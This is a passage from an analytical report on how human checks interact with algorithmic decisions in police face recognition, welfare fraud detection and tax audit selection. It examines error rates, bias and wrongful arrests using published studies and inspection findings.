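In sequential review, the examiner usually knows the software's answer. In independent fusion, the examiner rates without seeing that answer, and a formula combines the examiner's rating with the software's. The formula can also take account of how confident each rating is.

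The usual formula averages the software's score and the examiner's rating. The office first converts the software's score to the examiner's scale, so that the lowest and highest scores match the two ends. If the software's scores run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the examiner's ratings from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), a score of 0.6 becomes +1. If the examiner is certain the faces differ, she gives −3 and the average is −1, which points to different people. If she only thinks they probably differ and gives −1, the average is 0 and the case is undecided.

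In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested professional examiners from several countries. One examiner combined with the best program was more accurate than two examiners combined. For an office that already pays for a second examiner, software can therefore be the better second opinion.

*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) later examined when averaging fails. It used data from the 2018 test, which had 20 difficult pairs and 184 participants, and from an older test with 84 pairs and 73 participants. Both tests included students as well as professionals. The table gives average accuracy as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a true pair gets a higher rating than a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

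| Arrangement | 84-pair test | 20-pair test |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Two people, paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people, in the best possible pairings | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Every person averaged with the software | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close to the software's accuracy averaged with it, software alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging a person's judgments with the software's improved accuracy when the two were about equally accurate and reduced it when they were far apart. On the 84-pair test, combining each person with the software raised the average accuracy, but 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the software alone. On the 20-pair test, combining them lowered the average. A person could still improve on the software's result while scoring up to 0.092 below it on the 84-pair test and up to 0.188 below it on the 20-pair test, presumably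 because her mistakes were different enough from the software's.

The best arrangement looks a little better in the table than it would in practice, because Phillips and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best and then measured its benefit on the same people and photographs. The two tests gave very different cut-offs, so an office would have to test its own examiners to find one, and repeat this whenever it bought new software. The programs in these tests date from 2015 and 2017, and fewer people may be close enough in accuracy to a current program to improve its results.

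The area under the curve summarises accuracy across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the false positive and false negative rates an office would get at its chosen threshold.

Fusion is also harder to arrange in a one-to-many search than in these tests, because no examiner can rate millions of gallery images. An office could give an examiner the candidates in random order without scores, record her rating of each, and then average it with the software's score. She would still know that the software had selected everyone on the list, and she couldn't identify a true match that the search had left off.

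## What happens when police act on face recognition matches that a person has checked?

In real investigations, police may learn that a match was wrong only when the person they arrested turns out to have an alibi. If an operator wrongly rejects a correct match, police may never find out. Britain has an unusually full public record of how police use face recognition, because its forces share one national database and several official bodies have examined how they search it.

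### From a CCTV image to an arrest

A retrospective search starts with an image from a past crime, such as a frame from a shop's camera, a dashcam or a doorbell, whereas the cameras in Western Australia scanned people as they walked past. A trained operator runs the image against the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, taken by police of people they detain.

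The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a report by Britain's interior ministry on tests of the search algorithm, describes how police should handle the results. The operator compares the returned faces with the image from the crime. If she confirms a match, she passes it to the investigating officer, who compares the pictures again and must look for other evidence before acting. Police are supposed to treat the match as a lead and never as proof.

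| Check | What the checker has | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's threshold | A similarity score | Faces that score low | Lookalikes |
| Operator's comparison | The two photographs | Visible differences, such as a scar | Convincing lookalikes |
| Investigator's comparison | The same photographs, plus the operator's approval | An operator's careless slip | Whatever misled a careful operator |
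| Corroboration | Work records, phone data, witnesses | Lookalikes who were somewhere else | Errors in evidence that itself depends on the match |
| Interview after arrest | The person himself | Much of what is left | The arrest has already happened |

The software, the operator and the investigator all rely on the same image, so all three can mistake a lookalike for the burglar. In an invented example, the operator receives 100 wrong candidates and accepts 20, about the share that untrained volunteers accepted in the hardest band of the laboratory test described earlier. If the investigator's judgement were equally good and independent of hers, he would accept four of those 20. But he sees only the faces that fooled her and knows she approved them, so he might accept 12. Police would then arrest 12 innocent people, or only one if he first checked where each person was at the time of the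 crime and that cleared the other 11.

None of these checks would find a burglar whom the software left off the list or the operator rejected.

### Bias and the match threshold

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm, made by the company Cognitec. At the setting police use, it returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people whose photographs were in the test gallery.

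The false positive rate, which is the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one isn't in the gallery, differed widely by race. At a match threshold of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reported rates were 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 9.9% for Black women at that threshold, the highest rate of any group. Since the rate for all Black faces was 5.5%, the rate for Black men must have been much lower.

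The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" and that trained people look at every candidate. Their checks should reduce wrong matches for everyone, but the ratio between groups may not change. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. Suppose police search for 10,000 women from each group, none of them in the database. The software returns wrong candidates in 990 of the searches for Black women and about 10 of those for white women. If operators wrongly accept a candidate in one in five of these searches, 198 wrong matches remain for Black women and two for white women, which is still a ratio of about 100 to 1.

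A higher threshold narrows the gap, and police briefly used one in 2024. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, according to Wilding and Boffey, and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered an increase in the threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change within weeks.

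The false positives measured in the laboratory can't explain a fall that large. Even for Black women, the test produced wrong candidates in fewer than 10% of searches, yet the share of police searches with a candidate dropped by 42 percentage points. Either the higher threshold removed many correct matches, which would support the forces' complaint, or the software produces far more false positives when it searches real CCTV images against 19 million photographs than it did in the test, which would mean that many of the leads they missed had been wrong. Some correct matches did disappear. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the police inspectorate later found a fall in both false positives and successful matches. Police could measure how many of the lost candidates were correct by running images from cases solved by other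 means, such as DNA, at both thresholds.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that 74% of searches returned at least one possible match in the year to March 2026, and attributes the figure to the inspectorate. If the figure is right and measures the same thing as the 56%, police searches now return possible matches more often than before the threshold rose.

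The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from a different supplier, Idemia, and says police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government plans to make it available in 2027. The new algorithm should reduce the disparity, but laboratory tests of it can't show how well operators will judge the lookalikes it still returns.

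### What the inspectors found

The police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published its review of retrospective searches in November 2026. By then, police were making more than 300,000 search requests a year, up from about 20,000 searches in 2021. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000.

Biometric Update reports that police forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from their face recognition searches and often lacked the records to work out what the searches had contributed. Without those records, nobody can calculate how many of the matches that an operator and an investigator approved were correct.

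Experienced investigators generally knew that a match needed support from other evidence. Less experienced investigators often didn't, and they were more likely to request searches. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency, so this isn't a national count. They couldn't establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

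A national rule requires each police force to audit 1% of its face search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports the results for all 43 forces in England and Wales.

| Audit return | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
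| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

The first row understates compliance because the ten forces in the second row did more than the rule required. In total, twelve forces met the minimum, and 31 either didn't or couldn't show that they had. Even full compliance would reveal little about wrongful identifications. A force with 1,000 searches a year has to examine ten records. That is enough to notice that officers aren't writing down their reasons, but far too few to detect an error that occurs once in several hundred searches.

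At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the database. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users replied, and they may differ from the rest. The results could also overstate the training and knowledge of the police as a whole, because most existing training is for database operators, and many of the investigators who receive matches aren't operators.

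HMICFRS called the searches a valuable and proportionate tool when police use them appropriately, in its press release *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Officers can identify a suspect, or a missing or dead person, in seconds, and need to circulate fewer pictures of people in media appeals. The review also found that the public generally supports the searches and that police had taken steps to deal with bias. An earlier South Wales Police study, cited in the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), put the time for an identification at around fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it. These figures do not show how many of the identifications were correct.

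Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found similar gaps when it audited police forces. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the first five audits produced 107 recommendations, and that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras. Greater Manchester Police received only "limited" assurance on retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined who was responsible for what. The audits assessed compliance with data law, so a good result wouldn't have meant a low error rate. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator had also been unaware of the algorithm's bias until the week before, more than a year after police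 chiefs learned of it.

### Two wrongful arrests

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) traces the mistaken arrest to 2021, when, by Choudhury's account, somebody attacked him on a night out and police took him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept his custody photograph.

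The software later returned that photograph as a possible match for the burglar, another South Asian man. Officers compared the images and accepted the match, and Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, had Hampshire officers arrest Choudhury. He had been at work at the time of the burglary and says he had never visited Milton Keynes. He spent ten hours in a cell before Thames Valley officers interviewed him and showed him the burglar's picture. When he asked whether it looked like him, they laughed at the lack of resemblance.

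The interview was the first check to work. Officers had visually approved a match that looked absurd to colleagues who saw Choudhury in person, though the comparison may have been harder from images because the custody photograph was several years old. Corroboration also failed, since checking his whereabouts would have raised serious doubt before anybody drove to his house.

Thames Valley Police wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force still concluded that the arrest wasn't racial profiling, because officers had assessed the images themselves. But their assessment didn't remove any bias in how the software had selected those images.

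The American case began in April 2025, when a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store parking lot. When he learned it was stolen, he went to the sheriff's office, which ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that the software flagged Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. Investigators then showed a photo lineup to the buyer and his brother. Police arrested Richardson in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in custody there and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges. He told a local television station that he had lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

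An 85% match is a similarity score, not an 85% chance that police have the right man. That chance also depends on how many people the software searched and whether the seller was among them. The lineup was a weak check because witnesses, like the students in the previous section, can mistake the software's lookalike for the right person, and a second witness who sees the same face can make the same mistake.

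Richardson's time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. This evidence did not depend on his appearance, so it could have exposed the error, but he was arrested and spent almost three months in jail. The sheriff's office says it is incorrect to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor. The lineup is the only other investigative step that Reason could identify.

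An error rate would count both men equally as false positives, although one lost a day and the other lost 86. The difference was largely because a check that worked came much sooner in England. A police force that wants to measure the harm of false accusations therefore needs to record how long each mistake lasted.

### Why 15 known cases aren't an error rate

As of June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of those arrested, had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results. Police made several of these arrests despite obvious contrary evidence. We can't tell from this count how often such arrests happen.

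Calculating an error rate also requires the number of arrests that followed a face search, and no national count exists. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of 1,000 arrests but 0.015% of 100,000. The 15 is a minimum, because police may never tell a suspect that software picked him out, and someone who pleads guilty to avoid a long wait in jail is unlikely to appear on the list. The count also can't be used to compare face recognition with ordinary policing, in which officers also arrest innocent people because a witness was mistaken.

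British figures have the same weakness. According to NPCC documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database as of November 2025. Choudhury was arrested two months later, and he learned only after filing a complaint that software was involved. Two solicitors told Wilding they were working on further claims.

### What a 2% yield measures

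The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) counted 4,006 searches by Police Scotland in 2023–24 and 81 positive results. This is a yield of 2%, which does not mean that the other 98% of searches were errors. The Commissioner concluded that the technology was of limited overall effectiveness.

| Database | Searches | Positive results | Yield |
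|---|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | 3,813 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Child Abuse Image Database | 193 | 24 | 12.4% |
| Both | 4,006 | 81 | 2.0% |

Yield is the share of searches that gave investigators something to use. It is a sensible measure of how much searching a force must do for each lead, which was about 67 searches on the national database and eight on the child abuse database. But it doesn't distinguish correct results from errors. If a burglar has never been in custody, the correct result is no match. If his photograph is in the database but too blurred for the software to recognise, the result is a false negative. Both lower the yield. The Commissioner thought false negatives were a real problem, because low-quality Scottish custody images could leave people undetected, but we can't tell from the figures how common they were.

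The yield also doesn't measure how many of the 81 results were correct, or how many innocent people an operator had to look at and reject. A force could raise its yield by lowering the threshold or accepting weaker resemblances, but some of the additional "positive results" would be matches to the wrong person.

Figures from London comparing people with software have similar limits. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 of 17,760 images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025, according to figures obtained by Mike Neville, a former detective in the force. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that software made 2,126 of those identifications, and Neville asks why the force isn't investing in staff, who made the other 80%. The figures don't show which images each method attempted or how many identifications were right. If officers recognised the easy faces first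 and the software received the rest, a 20% share could be a good result. If the software searched all 17,760 images, it identified only 12%.

### Are the users to blame?

Police bodies often respond to a wrongful arrest by pointing out that the officer broke the rules. Robert Dillon is suing over his arrest for an attempted child abduction in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, about 300 miles from where he lived and worked. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which provides the face search system, replied that results are never "matches" and that the arresting officer was wrong to find probable cause, the legal basis for an arrest. It called the failure "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It also cited an agreement requiring local police to train officers before they used the system.

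This argument has considerable merit. People, not software, decided to make these arrests, and the British inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understand the limits of a match. A case from South Wales shows how much can depend on the person checking the match. The force paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested for stalking offences. He was only 32nd on the software's list of suggestions, so somebody had passed over 31 faces that the software ranked as more similar. If errors like these come from poor training, a force can reduce them without giving up a tool that finds real offenders.

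However, officers' mistakes also depend on things they don't choose, such as the threshold, the length of the list and the rules for keeping photographs of people who were never charged. British forces argued for the lower threshold partly by saying that bias posed little risk because people would make the final decisions. Since the forces used the human check to justify more wrong candidates, they can't reasonably leave its failures out of the system's error rate. Those failures were also foreseeable by 2026, because many users had no recent training and many didn't know the legal status of a match.

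The relevant number for comparing arrangements is how many innocent people police arrest after the software, operator and investigator have all played their part, whoever was at fault. Similarly, an airline's safety record would include a crash even if the pilot had ignored the manual. Whether an officer broke a rule still matters for discipline and for deciding who pays damages.

Forces could make the corroboration rule harder to skip by requiring an investigator to record, before any arrest, a fact that links the person to the crime and doesn't depend on his face. A supervisor who read that entry would have had a reason to ask where Choudhury was on the day of the burglary, or to call Richardson's employer. The requirement would also stall some investigations in which the match was correct but no second piece of evidence turned up. A force would have to count those cases too to tell whether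 the rule had prevented more harm than it caused.

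## What did human review change in welfare fraud cases?

Police records rarely make it possible to compare checked matches with unchecked ones, but the evidence from welfare offices is slightly better. Michigan's unemployment agency let software make some fraud findings alone and sent others to investigators, and it later re-examined both kinds. Press accounts usually say that 93% of the computer's findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those that involved a person. These figures don't establish that human involvement halved the error rate.

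### How MiDAS accused people

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began flagging people for unemployment fraud in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency never published the system's method, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs it from lawyers' accounts and court papers. MiDAS searched six years of records for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. It then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which most people checked only while they were receiving benefits, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter followed, announcing a finding of fraud. After 30 days without an appeal, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds to recover the benefits, plus a 400% penalty and interest.

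The agency had meanwhile laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud. It later acknowledged that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review at any stage.

Two rules caused much of the harm, according to the lawsuits. One spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency divided that sum by the quarter's 13 weeks and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including those when he claimed benefits.

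The other rule assumed that the employer was right whenever the two accounts differed. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, and the agency demanded over $13,000. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers, which an investigator might have learned by calling the employer in 2014. A judge dismissed the case nearly six years after the accusation.

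MiDAS looked like a success in financial terms. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

### What the agency found when it looked again

The agency published its results in stages, and the groups changed along the way.

| Published | Who made the finding | Findings re-examined | Reversed |
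|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | About 22,000 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings in the May batch, or 47.5%, although the Associated Press (2017) reported "about 44 percent". The matching 44% in the last row is a separate result. In all, the agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

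The fairest comparison therefore uses the final count, in which the agency had reversed 85% of computer-only findings and 44% of those referred to an investigator. If the 40,195 computer-only findings in that count include the first 22,000, the agency must have reversed only about 75% of the rest, so the 93% figure came from an unusually bad batch. The agency may also have changed how it divided the two groups. In May it described about 28,000 findings as having "some level of staff involvement", but in August it counted 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator.

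Claimants hadn't appealed any of the 62,784 findings. The agency counted another 4,955 that had already been resolved on appeal. The Associated Press reported that when Michigan's auditor general looked at appeals over alleged misrepresentation, the computer's finding of fraud had been upheld in 8% of them. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so that figure doesn't give the error rate for people who didn't.

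### Did investigators halve the error?

The 85% and 44% are shares of fraud findings that the agency later reversed, not false positive rates, so a fall from one to the other would not necessarily mean that the false positive rate fell.

Suppose the computer flags 1,000 claims and only 150 are fraudulent, so 85% of its findings are wrong without review. Investigators then check all 1,000 and uphold every real fraud, but 44% of the findings they uphold are wrong. They must then have upheld 118 false accusations and dismissed the other 732. Although the share of findings that are wrong would fall only by about half, the investigators would have cleared 86% of the innocent people.

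But the calculation assumes that investigators received the same mix of cases as those left to the computer, and the agency didn't assign cases at random. If it referred the more suspicious ones, perhaps 56% of those were fraudulent from the start. Investigators who approved every accusation without opening a file would then also have had 44% of their findings reversed, so we can't tell from the published rates whether the investigators were excellent or useless.

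Knowing how many referred cases investigators dismissed would help to tell these apart, but the re-examination covered only people who had received a fraud penalty.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) explains that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS's fraud label was still a serious false accusation, since it multiplied the bill by five. But an investigator who checked only the amounts could have confirmed thousands of findings that the agency later reversed.

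### When staff follow the same faulty rule

In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency broke down the reasons for the 6,872 reversals in the May batch, all of which had some staff involvement.

| Reason for reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| Averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| New information after contacting the claimant | 15% |
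| Information that arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| No overpayment | 5% |
| Returned by the state's hearing office | 0.5% |

The averaging behind nearly three-quarters of these reversals is a real case of the shared error described earlier. A clerk could check that $9,407.13 divided by 13 is $723.62 and confidently approve the finding.

The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging, so part of the reversal rate reflects a changed standard of proof. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which it often had trouble getting. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming, but the agency could no longer prove it. The reversal rate for the May batch would have been about 13% if all these findings had stood, and about 20% if the agency had left them out of the count. Neither figure can be compared with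 the computer-only group's rate, because the agency didn't publish the same breakdown for that group.

The 15% of reversals that followed contact with the claimant are better evidence of what a person can add, because in those cases somebody obtained information that hadn't been in the file. Staff have made all of Michigan's fraud findings since August 2015, and a court agreement and a state law later required this.

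Australia's Robodebt scheme made the averaging mistake over a longer period. It spread people's annual income, as reported to the tax office, evenly over fortnights and treated any mismatch with their benefit claims as a likely debt. The Royal Commission into the scheme found in 2023 that staff had previously made only limited use of averaging and had usually investigated a mismatch first, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. Those checks mattered because they showed when people had actually been paid. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

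### Amsterdam tries to replace the first check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker looks over every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. Investigators would still decide what to do about each flagged application. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

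The city prepared with unusual care. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model that lets people trace its predictions to individual characteristics. The city also measured its own caseworkers' bias, which agencies seldom do before they introduce software. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* report the results.

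| Who screened the applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, in tests | About equal | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, on live applications | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. It did the opposite among applications that hadn't. In tests, this nearly removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, and the corrected model seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

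Whether the original model was unfair depends on the measure. On one set of test data, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. But 33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise a third measure, wrongful flags as a share of everyone in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As Lighthouse Reports points out, when groups differ in how often their applications warrant investigation, narrowing the gap on one of these measures widens it on another.

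The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of the past cases used to train it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In data where half the cases deserve investigation, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that the application does. If only 7% deserve it, the same evidence implies a chance of about 9%. The city could have raised the cut-off, and Lighthouse Reports considers this part of the problem easy to fix.

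It is harder to explain why the bias returned in the opposite direction, though chance may have played a part. If equal numbers of men and women applied, chance could plausibly explain a 22% gap unless the model wrongly flagged roughly 300 or more of the 1,600 applicants.

The two accounts also disagree about what people did during the pilot. Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the claim that the model was "no better than a caseworker" compares its work on new applications with caseworkers' earlier work on different ones. The pilot would then be decent evidence that the model missed its targets, but weak evidence about which arrangement makes fewer errors.

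In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project's manager had wanted about another 12 months of testing. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose wrongful flags had also fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, has complained that nobody treated the return to caseworkers as a decision with its own bias. His complaint is fair, but an office can retrain or question a caseworker without spending years on a new system.

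### Britain hides the flag from the reviewer

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which people receive to cover the wait for their first benefit payment and later repay. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), it was the only machine learning model the department had deployed at the time, and four others were in development and testing.

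An employee decides every request that the model flags. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, the employee doesn't see the risk rating and isn't told that the model flagged the request. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests, including some that the model rated as low risk. This is a good design because employees can't defer to a flag they don't know about, and the low-risk requests let the department estimate what the model misses.

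In the published result, flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample. The department says that sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group and the results were not weighted, the ratio could not exceed 2. So the department must have weighted the results or drawn the same fraction of each group.

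Neither error rate can be calculated from the ratio of 2.9 alone. Fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances in 2024–25, or 7.5%. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be fraudulent, and reviewers would have to clear the other 78%. If fraud were rarer, the fraudulent share of flagged requests would be even smaller.

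The share of frauds the model catches is 2.9 times the share of requests it flags. If it flagged 2% of requests, it would catch about 6% of frauds. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, omits the number of requests flagged and many other details. The department argues that publishing them could help fraudsters.

The savings suggest that the model catches a small part of the fraud. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, cites a letter to MPs in which Peter Schofield, the department's top official, said that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests for advances flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. The department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. All the department's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, according to the National Audit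 Office, roughly a thousand times as much. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing far more advances fraud indirectly.

Human review also leaves some of the model's disparities between groups in place. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff rejected flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. Honest foreign claimants therefore faced a check more than twice as often as honest British ones. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flagged requests were only 0.58 times as likely to be rejected. The department saw minimal cause for concern, partly because a person always decides and the median delay for approved requests was one day, but it promised to retrain the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens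 in Britain, has since received assurances that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model. The nationality gap could still come from other details that differ between the groups.

All these figures count a flag as correct if the reviewer rejected the request. Hiding the score from the reviewer stops the model from influencing her directly, but she can still be wrong. If she tends to reject honest newcomers because their papers are incomplete, the model will look more accurate each time she wrongly rejects a request it flagged.

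### A simulation of checks on food benefits

None of the benefit systems described above has reliable answers for most of its cases. Chohlas-Wood's SNAP study, described earlier, has much better answers to start from, because state auditors re-interview a random sample of households and work out what each should have received. But the study is a simulation, in which Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded and assumed how many an AI tool would flag and how many of those staff would correct.

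In the study's "AI-based" strategy, a person still checks every flag. The simulation assumes that the tool can detect mistakes visible in the file, such as a wage a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip. The tool flags 80% of these mistakes, and 80% of its flags are real errors. Staff correct 80% of the real errors they check, so the strategy removes 64% of the detectable errors.

The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions would get their payment errors below the 6% penalty threshold.

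| Assumption | AI flags, checked by staff | Risk scores only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Tool detects only policy, data-entry and calculation errors | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| Tool also detects unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| Tool flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 19 | 27 | 27 |

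Risk scores alone achieve almost as much as the combined strategy. The main difference is cost. The combined strategy was cheaper in 22 of the 25 jurisdictions where both reached the target. In the simulation, a reviewer costs $40 an hour, of which the state pays $30. Checking a flag takes five minutes and costs the state $2.50, and 64% of checks lead to a correction, so each corrected error costs about $3.90. An ordinary search of one part of a file costs $5. If one search in ten covered a part that contained an error, and half of those searches succeeded, each correction would cost $100.

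The sevenfold difference in median cost reported earlier depends heavily on how often people's searches succeed without the tool. If ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, risk scores alone cost only 2.8 times as much as the combined strategy. A state might achieve part of that improvement by training its reviewers. These figures exclude the cost of building the AI tool and connecting it to state systems. The simulation also leaves out delays for applicants and wrongful refusals, so a strategy that corrected payments cheaply by burdening honest households with document requests would still look good.

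The combined strategy does worse when staff fail to correct a flagged error than when the tool fails to flag one. A case without a flag can still get an ordinary search, but in the main version reviewers don't search a flagged case any further once they have dealt with its flags. Chohlas-Wood also tested a version in which reviewers could search the unflagged parts of those files, starting with the riskiest cases. All 27 jurisdictions then got below the 6% target, including the District of Columbia, which had narrowly missed it in the main version, but the reviews cost more in most places.

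## Who picks better cases for tax audits and inspections, officials or algorithms?

Chohlas-Wood's simulation assumes that staff carry out the checks that software proposes. When Senegal's tax authority let an algorithm choose half of its planned audits, inspectors did not carry out many of those audits, and the algorithm's choices uncovered less evasion than the inspectors' own. But in a second experiment in Senegal, on property tax, an algorithm valued homes much better than officials did, and it did best when officials had no part in the valuation.

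### How Senegal split its audits

Until 2018, Senegalese inspectors chose every audit themselves, using rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms they had audited recently, but no formula. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a new process in which inspectors first submitted their own choices and an algorithm then chose about the same number of firms in each tax office. A committee removed a few state-owned companies and some firms with recent audits.

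The experiment covered full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year, and desk audits, which one inspector does from the office. In the first two years, 364 of the desk audits were of firms picked at random.

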